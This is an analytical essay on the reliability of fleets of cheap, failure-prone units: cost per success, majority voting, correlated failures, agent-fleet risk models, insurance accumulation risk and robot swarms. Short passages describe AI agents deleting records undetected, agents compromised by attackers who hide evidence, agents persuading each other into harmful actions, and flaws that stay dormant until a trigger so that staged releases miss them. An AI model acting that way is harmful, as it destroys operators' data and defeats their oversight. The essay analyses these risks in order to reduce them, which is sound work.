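The expected cost per success is lowest where *r* × *c*′(*r*) = *c*(*r*) + *H*. On the price curve above, the best reliability is 75 percent with no outside harm, 90 percent with *H* at $72,000, and 99 percent with *H* at $9.8 million. Once the harm is large, a hundredfold increase in *H* cuts the best failure rate on this curve to about a tenth of what it was.

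If successful runs also carry the risk, each success costs $72,000 more whichever drone the owner buys, so the best reliability stays the same.

*H* can be large even when no outsider gets hurt. In *Cost & Reliability of Launch Vehicles*, Pinto counts the replacement rocket, the investigation, design changes, higher insurance rates and downtime among the costs of a failed launch. An operator who has to investigate every failed drone will want more reliable drones than one who just launches another.

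Another option is to keep the unreliable unit and have a person make its riskiest decisions. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) counts three costs: running the agent, passing decisions to people, and a penalty for each error the agent makes on its own. Suppose a human decision costs $5 more than an automatic one and an error costs $10,000. Passing the decision to a person then saves money on average whenever the agent's chance of error is above 1 in 2,000. The model has no penalty for human errors, so it somewhat overstates the benefit of passing decisions to people.

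All these calculations treat harm as something that money can compensate for. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) multiply the chance that an agent breaks a safety rule by the severity of the result. But they leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard limit, because they argue that averaging would hide rare catastrophes. An agent that caused the most severe kind of harm in 1 task out of 100 would still score 0.99 out of 1 on their safety measure, though it would have a 63 percent chance of causing such harm at least once in 100 tasks.

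A hard limit makes sense for deaths and other irreversible harm, and an operator can combine it with the cost formula. The operator first uses (1 − *p*)^*N*, the chance of no serious accident in *N* runs, to rule out any unit that is too dangerous for the planned number of runs, then picks the remaining unit with the lowest cost per success. To keep the chance of a serious accident below 1 percent over a million runs, *p* has to be below about one in 100 million.

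### Cheap attempts also help attackers

An attacker often needs only one success. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the price of a Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone, at $35,000. Fewer than one in ten hit its target in Ukraine, so each target struck cost roughly $350,000. The most cost-effective Russian missile, probably the Kh-22, got through about 95 percent of the time but cost around $1 million per target struck.

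Both drone figures have since risen. CSIS's *Russia's Massed Strikes* puts the hit rate at nearly 20 percent, and UNITED24 Media's *From $300K to $70K* cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of about $70,000 per drone. The cost per target hit is therefore about $350,000 again.

That average applies to an attacker who will accept whatever gets through. An attacker who wants a 95 percent chance of hitting one particular target would need 28 drones with a 10 percent hit rate. At $35,000 each, they would cost $980,000, about as much as the missile.

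The hit rate also depends on how many drones fly together, so these attempts are not really independent. CSIS reports that staggered waves use up the defenders' interceptors faster. But the hit rate fell to 5 percent in some large attacks deep into Ukraine and reached 40 to 50 percent in attacks of 100 to 200 drones a day, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*.

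Attackers may also leave harm to third parties out of their costs. A drone that misses a power station and hits a block of flats costs Russia no more than one that lands in a field, so this calculation gives Russia no reason to make its drones more reliable.

The same arithmetic applies to software. If one run of an AI agent has a 1 percent chance of breaking into a computer, 300 independent runs have a 95 percent chance of at least one break-in. To prevent a break-in, the defender has to stop all 300 runs, which cost the attacker $600 at $2 each.

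### Restarting instead of preventing every crash

Computing companies have run large numbers of cheap, failure-prone machines for decades. *Web Search for a Planet* (Barroso, Dean and Hölzle, 2003) described how Google ran its search engine on more than 15,000 ordinary PCs. Software handled breakdowns, and Google paid a fraction of the cost of a system built from fewer high-end servers.

Programmers can treat a crashed program much like a broken PC. They can let a faulty process die and have another process restart it, instead of trying to prevent every crash. Users of Erlang, a programming language developed for telephone systems, call this "let it crash". The approach is closely associated with Armstrong's *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (2003).

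In *Crash-Only Software* (2003), Candea and Fox proposed programs that have no orderly shutdown. The only way to stop one is to crash it, and starting it always runs its recovery code. Because that code runs regularly, programmers are more likely to find its bugs. One of their prototypes could restart single components in under a second. Under deliberately introduced faults, it completed 78 percent more client requests than a version without such restarts.

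The design makes several demands on the rest of the system:

- Important data has to live outside the program, in a store that survives crashes.
- The off switch has to be outside too, so that it works without the program's cooperation.
- Every request needs a time limit, after which the system assumes that the program has failed.
- Most requests have to be safe to repeat. "Mark invoice 12 as paid" is safe to send twice, but "charge this card $40" is not.

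Limits on retries matter as well, because a flood of repeated requests can bring down a program that has only just recovered.

When a restart causes little disruption, so does a false alarm. Candea and Fox would restart a suspicious component before proving it had failed, since leaving it running could be worse than restarting a healthy one. This seems to be one of the best uses of a disposable AI copy, because its operator can shut it down on a weak suspicion, provided its work is safe to interrupt.

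The approach depends on failed processes stopping cleanly. A time limit can catch a program that has gone silent, but a program with a partial failure may keep running and give wrong answers on time. The agent that deletes billing records would also meet every time limit. Candea and Fox say that their design does not handle partial failures or errors in the data.

### Outvoting wrong answers

One remedy for wrong answers is to ask several units and take a vote. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. He wanted to know how to build a reliable computer from parts that sometimes send the wrong signal.

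His simplest method gives the same input to three identical machines and accepts the majority's answer. If each machine is wrong 10 percent of the time, at least two are wrong together only 2.8 percent of the time. The part that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails with chance ε (epsilon), and each machine is wrong with chance η (eta), then:

chance of a wrong result = ε + (1 − 2ε) × (3η² − 2η³)

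A long calculation repeats this vote many times, feeding each result into the next vote. If the vote counter fails 1 percent of the time, an initial error rate of 10 percent falls to 3.7 percent, then 1.4 percent, and settles just above 1 percent. If the counter fails 20 percent of the time, the error rate climbs from 10 percent to 22, then 27, then 31 percent, and approaches 50 percent, which is no better than a coin toss.

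Repeated voting makes a fairly good signal worse instead of better when the parts fail more than one time in six. That limit applies only in the most favourable arrangement, and von Neumann's full proof for a whole network required parts that fail less than 0.73 percent of the time.

That design also roughly tripled the number of parts with every step in the calculation. A calculation with 160 steps would need about 2 × 10^76 parts, which von Neumann thought was somewhat more than the likely number of electrons in the universe.

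His more practical method replaces each wire with a large bundle of wires. The computer reads a "yes" if at least 93 percent of the wires in a bundle carry a signal and a "no" if at most 7 percent do. This method can make the machine reliable only if the parts fail less than 1.07 percent of the time, however large the bundles are.

Below that limit, larger bundles greatly improve reliability. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that should run for eight hours between errors. If its parts failed 0.5 percent of the time, it would need bundles of 14,000 wires. Bundles of 17,500 would make it about 1,600 times more reliable. He called this impractical with the technology of the day.

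These results depend heavily on errors being independent. When one wire splits into three, all three carry the same mistake, so a vote among them can't correct it. Von Neumann therefore shuffled the wires between steps so that each vote combined signals from different sources. Shuffling doesn't help when every machine runs the same faulty program. Armstrong wrote that copying works against hardware errors, but "replicating faulty software doesn't help at all".

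## Why identical copies fail together

Armstrong described the extreme case, in which every copy has the same fault and encounters it at the same moment. Most fleets fall somewhere between that and fully independent failures, but if even one failure in ten has a shared cause, spare units lose most of the protection they should give.

### One shared failure in ten

Safety engineers in nuclear power and aviation often describe shared failures with a single number, the beta factor (β). It is the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause that knocks out the other units too, such as a design flaw, or a flood in the room where all the pumps stand. If each unit fails with chance *p*, the chance that all *N* units fail is roughly:

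β × *p* + ((1 − β) × *p*)^*N*

The first part is the chance that the shared cause strikes, and the second is the chance that every unit happens to fail separately at the same time. For units that each fail 1 percent of the time, this gives:

| Units | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 1% of failures are shared | All fail, if 10% are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
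| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Suppose each unit fails once in 100 tries, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that affects every unit. Two units then both fail about once in 1,000 tries, instead of once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. Using three units, or even a hundred, hardly lowers the rate at which they all fail, because the shared cause still makes every unit fail once in 1,000 tries.

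Making each unit more reliable doesn't necessarily prevent joint failures either. Suppose engineers halve the rate of separate failures, for example by fitting better bearings, and leave the shared cause alone. Each unit then fails a little over half as often as before, but the chance that two fail together falls only from 0.108 percent to 0.102 percent. Halving the rate of failures from the shared cause instead would cut that chance to 0.058 percent.

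Shared bugs also make large fleets less reliable. The fleet of 100 drones in the earlier example, each 90 percent reliable, almost never falls short of the 80 it needs if failures are independent. But if a tenth of the failures come from a bug that grounds every drone, that bug alone stops the mission once in 100 tries.

The beta factor is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit, whereas a bad batch of batteries might ground 30 drones out of 100. An engineer also needs failure records to estimate it, and a new AI model has few. The figure would also depend on how the operator uses the copies, since two copies that read the same misleading document are probably more likely to fail at the same time than two working on unrelated problems.

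### A thousand copies, ten opinions

Statisticians describe the same dependence with a correlation, ρ (rho). It is 0 for units that fail independently and 1 for units that always fail together. For two units that each fail with chance *p*:

chance that both fail = *p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 1 percent and ρ at 0.1, the probability that both copies fail is about 1 in 900. A correlation of 0.1 therefore raises that probability about as much as a beta factor of 0.1 does.

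Correlation also limits how much an operator can learn by asking many copies the same question. Averaging independent answers cancels out their random errors, and the variance of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. If every pair of answers has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ. The *N* copies are then only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

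effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

| Copies | Effective number at ρ = 0.01 | At ρ = 0.1 | At ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Any number of copies is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the copies' errors. When ρ is 0.1, the first ten copies are equivalent to about five independent ones, and the next 990 add fewer than five more.

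Suppose a company asks 1,000 copies whether a repair to its billing program is safe, and 600 approve. If each copy were equally likely to approve or reject the repair, and their answers were independent, the approval rate would typically fall within about 1.6 percentage points of 50 percent. A 60 percent approval rate would then be overwhelming evidence that each copy is more likely to approve than reject. If the correlation between answers were 0.1, the typical deviation would be 16 points, and 60 percent approval could easily be chance.

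The effective number of independent copies applies to averages and votes. It doesn't measure the chance that every copy fails at once, because two fleets with the same correlation between pairs of copies can have very different rates of total failure.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The obvious remedy is to stop using identical copies. In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers hoped to get independent failures through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the programs vote on the output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

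Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

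Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the four programs went wrong in borderline cases. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several with others.

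Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They said that N-version programming might still work if designers allowed for errors that coincide. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Counting the tests that two programs both fail may overstate the danger for systems that only need to detect a problem, because the programs can still give different wrong answers. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever their results differed. This check would miss an error only if both programs gave the same wrong answer.

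Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI models in place of the students. They got 48 working programs, written in three programming languages by models from several companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against 115 expected. Many made the same geometry mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

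Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, mostly by overruling the occasional terrible program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed only 419 times. Those 419 failures probably remained because two programs made the same mistake and outvoted a third that was right.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

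Programmers who never speak to each other can still fail together if some parts of a problem are simply harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. For each input, take the chance *d* that a program by a randomly chosen programmer gets it wrong. On any single input, two separately written programs fail independently. Over all inputs, they don't:

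chance that both fail = (average of *d*)² + variance of *d*

The first part is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that on 1 input in 100, half of all programs fail, and that no program fails on the other 99. The average program then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 input in 40,000. Instead, they fail together on 1 in 400, a hundred times as often.

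If half of programmers get the hard inputs wrong, a majority vote among three programs will be wrong on half of those inputs, as often as one program alone. Voting would help slightly if 40 percent of programmers got them wrong, and would do harm if 60 percent did. Eckhardt and Lee worked out a condition under which several versions are better than one.

Copies of a single AI model are more likely to fail together than separately written programs. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, every copy fails on the same inputs, and a second copy adds no protection. Randomness in text generation reduces this problem. If the model gets a hard question wrong half the time, a second copy may well get it right, but if it gets the question wrong 99 percent of the time, extra copies mostly repeat the error.

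Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* and showed that programs developed by different methods are less likely to fail together than programs developed by the same method, because different inputs are hard for them. If the inputs that defeat one method are easy for the other, two programs can even fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

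An operator who tries to make copies fail independently can't easily prove that it has worked. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes about 30 billion hours of testing without a joint failure, or more than three million years.

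### A model of an agent fleet

The units discussed so far fail side by side. AI agents can also spread problems to each other, because they share tools and passwords and read each other's output. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, combine both effects in one model, using the mathematics that bank supervisors apply to loans that default together.

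They start with a single agent, whose expected harm is:

chance of a harmful action × severity of the harm × reach

Reach is how much the agent could affect, such as the number of records or accounts it can access. Severity falls if the operator can detect the harm in time and repair it. Suppose a billing agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per run of deleting every customer record it can reach. If it can reach 100,000 records and each lost record costs $50, the expected harm is $5,000 per run. Backups that restore 90 percent of the deleted records reduce that to $500, and also restricting the agent to 1,000 records reduces it to $5.

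The chance of a harmful action grows with the number of steps the agent takes before anyone reviews its work, just as the risk of a serious accident grows with the number of runs. When the risk per step is small, doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the total risk under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, although they write that it more than doubles it. At their 0.4 percent per step, the total risk is 4.7 percent for 12 steps and 9.2 percent for 24.

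Multiplying the averages of three risk factors understates the expected harm if the factors rise together. An attacker who takes over an agent raises all three by making harmful actions more likely, hiding the evidence and looking for more systems to reach. In a simulation where 3 percent of sessions came under attack, the expected loss was $1,775 per session, while the product of the averages was $838. Of the worst sessions, 98 percent were under attack.

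Nagaraj and Lee then compare fleets by the reserve the owner would need per agent to cover losses in 99 cases out of 100:

| Fleet | Reserve per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | $2,245 |
| 256 agents that fail independently | $153 |
| 256 agents that share one model | $782 |

Sharing a model makes the reserve about five times as large. By Nagaraj and Lee's own numbers, though, a shared-model fleet still needs about 65 percent less reserve per agent than one agent on its own, so their claim that it gets essentially no benefit from pooling its risks is too strong.

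#### The floor under a large fleet

In the central theorem, each agent's harm is the sum of its share of a shock that hits every agent, such as a bad model update, and its own separate mishaps. As the fleet grows, only the separate mishaps average out.

In the numerical example, the shock has a 3 percent chance of happening and does 1 unit of harm to each agent. Separate mishaps add an average of 0.15 per agent, so an agent's expected harm is 0.18. Nagaraj and Lee look at the worst 5 percent of cases. In a large fleet, the shock occurs in three-fifths of these cases, so the average harm per agent in them is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752, and adding more agents would not have lowered it. Because the harm per agent stays near 0.75, the fleet's total harm in these cases grows in proportion to its size.

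#### Spread from agent to agent

In the second part of the model, one compromised agent can infect others. Multiply the number of agents it is connected to by the chance that the trouble passes along each connection, and call the result *R*. If *R* is below 1, outbreaks stay small. Above 1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a share *S* of a large fleet, where:

*S* = 1 − *e*^(−*RS*)

An outbreak reaches 31 percent of the fleet when *R* is 1.2 and 80 percent when *R* is 2. Splitting the fleet with an *R* of 2 into 16 unconnected groups limits an outbreak that starts in one group to 5 percent of the whole fleet. An attacker who gets into all 16 groups separately can still reach 80 percent.

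Agents can also persuade each other to take harmful actions. Nagaraj and Lee give an example where technical connections contribute 0.8 to *R* and persuasion adds another 0.4. The total of 1.2 is above the threshold, so an operator who checked only the technical connections would wrongly think the fleet was safe.

### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

The common-shock floor follows almost directly from how Nagaraj and Lee set up the problem. They include the same shock in every agent's losses, so averaging across agents cannot remove it. The mathematics is sound and applies to drones or bank loans as much as to AI, but it does not establish whether agents running on the same model suffer such shocks, or how often.

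The size of the floor depends almost entirely on that frequency. If the shock in the numerical example happened once in 10,000 cases instead of 3 times in 100, harm per agent in the worst 5 percent of cases would fall from 0.75 to 0.152, barely above the 0.15 from separate mishaps. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that all their numbers are illustrative, and that an operator may have seen one fleet-wide failure in its whole history, or none, which is too few to estimate the frequency reliably.

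The model also probably understates how hard it is to escape the shock. Its independent fleet has no common shock, and Nagaraj and Lee conclude that policy should limit dependence on any single AI model. But different authors wrote the programs in both anti-missile experiments, and the programs still failed together. Switching to several AI models should lower the floor, but probably not to zero.

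Nagaraj and Lee themselves give another reason for doubt. Even if agents share no model or other built-in feature, their losses can rise and fall together if each agent copies part of its peers' behaviour and copies more of it in a crisis. This happens, for example, if agents normally pass on 10 percent of the average harm around them and 60 percent in a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption that agents defer more under stress a conjecture, and nobody has tested it.

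The persuasion example is fragile in a different way. Adding 0.8 and 0.4 is correct only if an agent persuaded to take a harmful action can then also spread the technical compromise. If it can only repeat the argument, only the larger number should be compared with the threshold, and at 0.8 the fleet stays safe. The threshold also assumes that agents connect at random, whereas real agents tend to cluster around a few shared tools.

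The claim that checking afterwards does not lower the floor for irreversible harm rests on a similar assumption. Nagaraj and Lee assume that review comes too late to stop the action, and they say the result would weaken if reviewers could block some of these actions in advance. It still seems right, and not very surprising, that an operator has to prevent an irreversible action beforehand or give fewer agents the ability to take it.

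If 40 agents fail within an hour, even an accurate count doesn't show whether they shared a flaw, infected each other or copied each other. Using different models might help with a shared flaw, but agents on different models can still copy each other. An infection calls for cutting the connections between agents. An operator who misjudges the cause may spend a lot of money on the wrong protection.

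### When every claim arrives at once

Insurers call this problem accumulation risk, the danger that one event triggers claims on many policies. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, there will be more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies use the same AI model and claim only when it fails, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The expected cost is the same, but an insurer with $30 million in reserve would survive the independent claims and go bankrupt when the shared model failed.

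Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three companies' models account for over 80 percent of deployments. If the three had equal shares, a defect at one would affect more than a quarter of all deployments. An insurer can't avoid this by adding clients, because most new clients will use the same three suppliers. Spreading the 1,000 companies evenly over three models would cut the loss in the worst likely year to about $333 million, but there would be three such years in a century instead of one.

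Insurers carry much of this risk without knowing it. According to Trout and colleagues, most of it falls under ordinary cyber and liability policies that were priced without accounting for AI agents. In a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half of the underwriters thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

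Trout and colleagues want insurers to track which clients depend on which AI models, and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) to estimate how large the combined losses could get. They also suggest that policies clearly define when many losses count as a single event. They would, for now, exclude losses caused by a failure at the company that supplies the model. They would rely on catastrophe bonds, a shared fund among AI developers and government support for the largest disasters.

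These measures mostly affect who pays for a failure. An exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the client with the loss, and Trout and colleagues admit that exclusions widen the gap in coverage. The proposal most likely to reduce the harm itself is an industry-funded research body that would study shared failures and develop ways to make agents safer when deployed in large numbers. American insurers already fund something similar for car crashes. Tracking could also help if insurers charged more to clients whose whole business runs on one model, though a small company may have no affordable alternative. The lead author works for a company set up to insure AI, so he has a commercial interest in showing that the risk is manageable.

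### What sameness is good for

Operators run thousands of identical copies despite the risk of shared failures, mainly because a single fix repairs all of them. When an operator corrects a flaw in the model, it can put the new weights on its servers, and every later run starts without the flaw. Drone mechanics would have to replace a bad part on each aircraft separately. Test results also carry over between copies.

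Identical copies also reveal rare flaws quickly. Suppose each of 10,000 copies does ten tasks a day, and a flaw spoils 1 task in 10,000. A single copy would run for about 1,000 days before its first failure, but the fleet would have ten failures a day. If engineers need to see 20 failures to recognise the pattern, they would find the flaw in two days.

Now suppose the operator splits the fleet evenly among five models, each with its own flaw that is just as rare. The fleet still averages ten failures a day, but only two come from each flaw, so each flaw is harder to learn from. Engineers need ten days to collect 20 examples of each, by which time there have been 100 failures instead of 20, and they have five flaws to fix. In practice, the other four models are probably also worse than the best one, and an attacker who only has to break into one model gets five chances.

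In return, the mixed fleet has a smaller worst-case failure. A flaw that stops every copy of a model stops all 10,000 copies in the uniform fleet but only 2,000 in the mixed one. Whether that is worth the extra failures depends on the job. If the copies summarise documents, a day without service is a nuisance, and the uniform fleet is probably the better choice. If they run hospital admissions, keeping 80 percent of them working could matter more than avoiding a few dozen minor errors. Irreversible harm also favours the mixed fleet, because repairing every copy at once doesn't restore the records they have deleted.

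A bad fix can reach every copy as quickly as a good one. The usual precaution is a staged release, in which the operator updates perhaps 100 of the 10,000 copies and waits before updating the rest. Nagaraj and Lee count this as a way of lowering the floor, because it reduces the share of the fleet that a bad update can hit. It delays the full update somewhat but keeps most of the benefit of having identical copies. Waiting works best against flaws that show up soon after the update. If a flaw appears only after the wait, on a certain date or when an attacker sends a particular message, the first 100 copies will run normally and the operator will install the update on the other 9,900.

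## Experiments with robot swarms that contain broken robots

A broken robot can hinder the working robots around it, even when robots fail independently. The reliability formulas leave this out because they treat a failed unit as missing. Several research groups have studied what happens when a failed robot remains in the group, mostly in swarms, which are groups of simple robots that coordinate without a leader. Each robot follows a few rules and reacts only to the robots near it.

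Researchers often claimed that robot swarms are inherently robust because they have no leader and many identical members, so losing any one robot should hardly matter. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, observed that few papers supported this claim with theory or experiments, and set out to check it.

### A swarm held together by radio

The test case was a swarm that travels to a target and surrounds it, as marine robots might one day surround an oil spill. The robots have no information about their location. Each one broadcasts a short-range radio message with its own identity and those of its neighbours. If a robot loses contact with a neighbour, and only two or three of its remaining neighbours are still in touch with the lost one, it treats this as a sign that it is drifting out of the swarm and turns back.

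The target carries a beacon. Robots that detect the beacon turn back whenever they lose any connection, while the rest tolerate some losses. This small difference makes the whole swarm drift towards the beacon.

Winfield and Nembrini listed six faults a robot could have and worked out how each would affect five things the swarm does: staying together, keeping its radio network connected, moving to the beacon, avoiding obstacles and surrounding the target. They assumed only a few robots had the fault, conservatively under 5 percent of the swarm.

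| What fails | Effect on the swarm |
|---|---|
| Everything, as with a dead battery | None, apart from the lost robot |
| Beacon sensor | Almost none |
| Collision sensors | Minor: the robot may hit obstacles or the target |
| Radio | Minor: the robot wanders off |
| Control software | Minor if the robot drives away, serious if it stops with its radio on |
| Motors | Serious whenever the swarm has to move |

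Of the 30 combinations of fault and behaviour, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six were serious. All six serious cases involve a robot that can't travel but still has a working radio. Its neighbours still treat it as a member of the swarm, so they turn back when they lose contact with it, and it can hold the whole group in place. Total failure is the least serious fault for the swarm because a dead robot sends no signal, and the others steer around it and leave.

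These ratings cover only the swarm's own work. A robot with a broken radio counts as a minor problem because the swarm can do without it, but a lost robot driving around at random could be a serious problem for anyone in its way.

Winfield and Nembrini also tried a simple formula. Let *a* be the chance that a robot becomes an anchor and *d* the chance that it dies completely. Then:

chance that the swarm works = (1 − *a*)^*N* − *d*^*N*

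The first part of the formula is the chance that no robot becomes an anchor, and the second is the chance that every robot dies. If each robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an anchor (*a*) and a 1 in 10 chance of dying (*d*), the best swarm has only three or four robots. Three robots succeed 99.6 percent of the time, 100 robots about 90 percent and 1,000 robots 37 percent. These results shouldn't be taken as design advice, and Winfield and Nembrini attach a warning to them. The formula assumes that one anchor always stops the swarm and that one surviving robot can finish the job, and neither is true of their swarm. It does show how a rare fault that affects every robot can outweigh a common one as the swarm grows.

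### Ten robots and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the anchoring effect with ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled laboratory robots. Their swarm used infrared light instead of radio. A robot turns away from any neighbour that gets too close, and if it hasn't had to do so for 2.5 seconds, it heads for its estimate of the middle of the swarm. Robots with a clear view of the beacon keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference moves the swarm towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. The swarm needs at least five robots to move this way.

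Bjerknes and Winfield disabled one or two robots and timed how long the rest took to get away from them. They ran each case ten times.

| Failed robots | Average time to break free |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One with dead motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two with dead motors only | 1,279 seconds |

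One dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, which is small compared with the variation between runs. One robot with dead motors and working infrared signals delayed it by more than nine minutes. With two such robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and in those runs it left up to three healthy robots behind, still circling the broken ones.

A low battery can stop a robot's motors while leaving its signals on. Timmis, Ismail and colleagues (2016), in *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems*, let the batteries of four e-puck robots run down and found that the robots kept signalling for 26 to 30 minutes after their wheels had stopped. A robot that runs out of power therefore acts as an anchor for nearly half an hour before it becomes a harmless obstacle. In their simulations of a ten-robot swarm, the others got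 away from one or two such robots, but three failing at once stopped the swarm permanently.

A swarm can therefore look robust or fragile depending on which failure the researchers test. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) reports that the remaining robots kept working after some had failed, but in its foraging test a failure only reduced the number of robots available for work, which is a kind of failure swarms were already good at surviving.

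### Why adding robots can make things worse

Bjerknes and Winfield then estimated what would happen in larger swarms. A swarm's width grows with the square root of the number of robots, so a larger one has further to go before its last member is clear of a broken robot. Its speed falls by the same square root. The two effects together make the escape time proportional to the number of robots, *N*:

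escape time = 87.9 seconds × *N*

The constant comes from the 879 seconds that ten robots needed to escape one anchor.

The expected number of new failures during one escape also grows roughly with the square of the swarm's size, because a larger swarm has more robots that can fail and takes longer to escape. But the number of failures the swarm can survive grows only in proportion to its size. Bjerknes and Winfield put that number at a tenth of the swarm, since ten robots always escaped from one anchor but not from two. They assumed that each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, a figure from an earlier study of 13 robots. On these figures, expected failures exceed the number the swarm can survive at about 33 robots.

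Putting their numbers into the formula for at least *k* successes out of *N* gives:

| Robots | Escape time | Expected failures in that time | Failures tolerated | Chance that the swarm keeps going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 80 | 117 minutes | 17 | 8 | Under 1% |

If each robot lasts 24 hours on average instead of eight, a swarm can have up to 70 robots, rather than 20, and still be about 90 percent reliable. An owner who wants a big swarm of this kind therefore can't simply buy cheaper robots and more of them.

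The exact numbers are unreliable because they extend measurements on ten robots to swarms several times larger and assume that every failure is of the worst kind. But the trend seems right. *Bugs with Features* (Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka, 2025) simulated swarms of 25 to 60 robots that steer by sight, and the same percentage of stuck robots again seemed to hurt larger swarms more.

Bjerknes and Winfield limit their argument to tasks where the result depends on robots interacting. If each robot can do the job alone and extra robots only speed it up, a broken one has much less opportunity to hold back the others.

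### Finding the robot that is still signalling

Both of Winfield's papers suggest giving swarms something like an immune system, so that working robots can detect a faulty neighbour and limit its influence. The simplest detector is a heartbeat, a signal that each robot sends at regular intervals. When the signal stops, the neighbours assume the robot has failed. But Shefi and colleagues point out that a robot may keep broadcasting when it can no longer move. A heartbeat therefore detects a robot that has failed completely, which is fairly harmless, but misses an immobile one that is still broadcasting and can hold back the swarm.

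The simulated robots of Shefi and colleagues look for movement instead. This is difficult for a robot with only a camera, because its own motion makes everything around it appear to move. Each robot therefore pauses now and then to check whether its neighbours are moving, a method borrowed from locusts, which stop and start as they march.

The drawback is false alarms, since two robots that pause at the same time can each mistake the other for a broken one. The robots therefore only keep their distance from a nearby robot that seems broken, and ignore one that is further away. They reassess at each pause, so a mistake doesn't last and does little harm.

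Another way to catch a partial failure is to compare what a robot reports with what its neighbours observe. In *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues, 2018), each simulated robot recorded six yes-or-no values about itself, such as whether it was moving at more than a fifth of its top speed. Its neighbours estimated most of the same values from their own sensors. A robot with a dead motor would report that it was moving, because its controller was still sending commands to the wheels, but its neighbours would detect no movement. If the mismatch lasted, one neighbour ran tests to find the cause, or matched the symptoms to a fault the swarm had encountered before.

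O'Keeffe and colleagues tried this on the beacon task with one to five of the ten robots faulty, and the swarm did much better in most cases. But the method needs reliable communication, and the simulated robots could repair themselves in ways that real ones mostly can't.

An earlier method treats whatever most robots are doing as normal and flags the exceptions, so nobody needs to define correct behaviour in advance. However, it would work badly when most of the robots share a fault. If a software update made seven robots out of ten drive in circles, the method would flag the three that were still driving properly.

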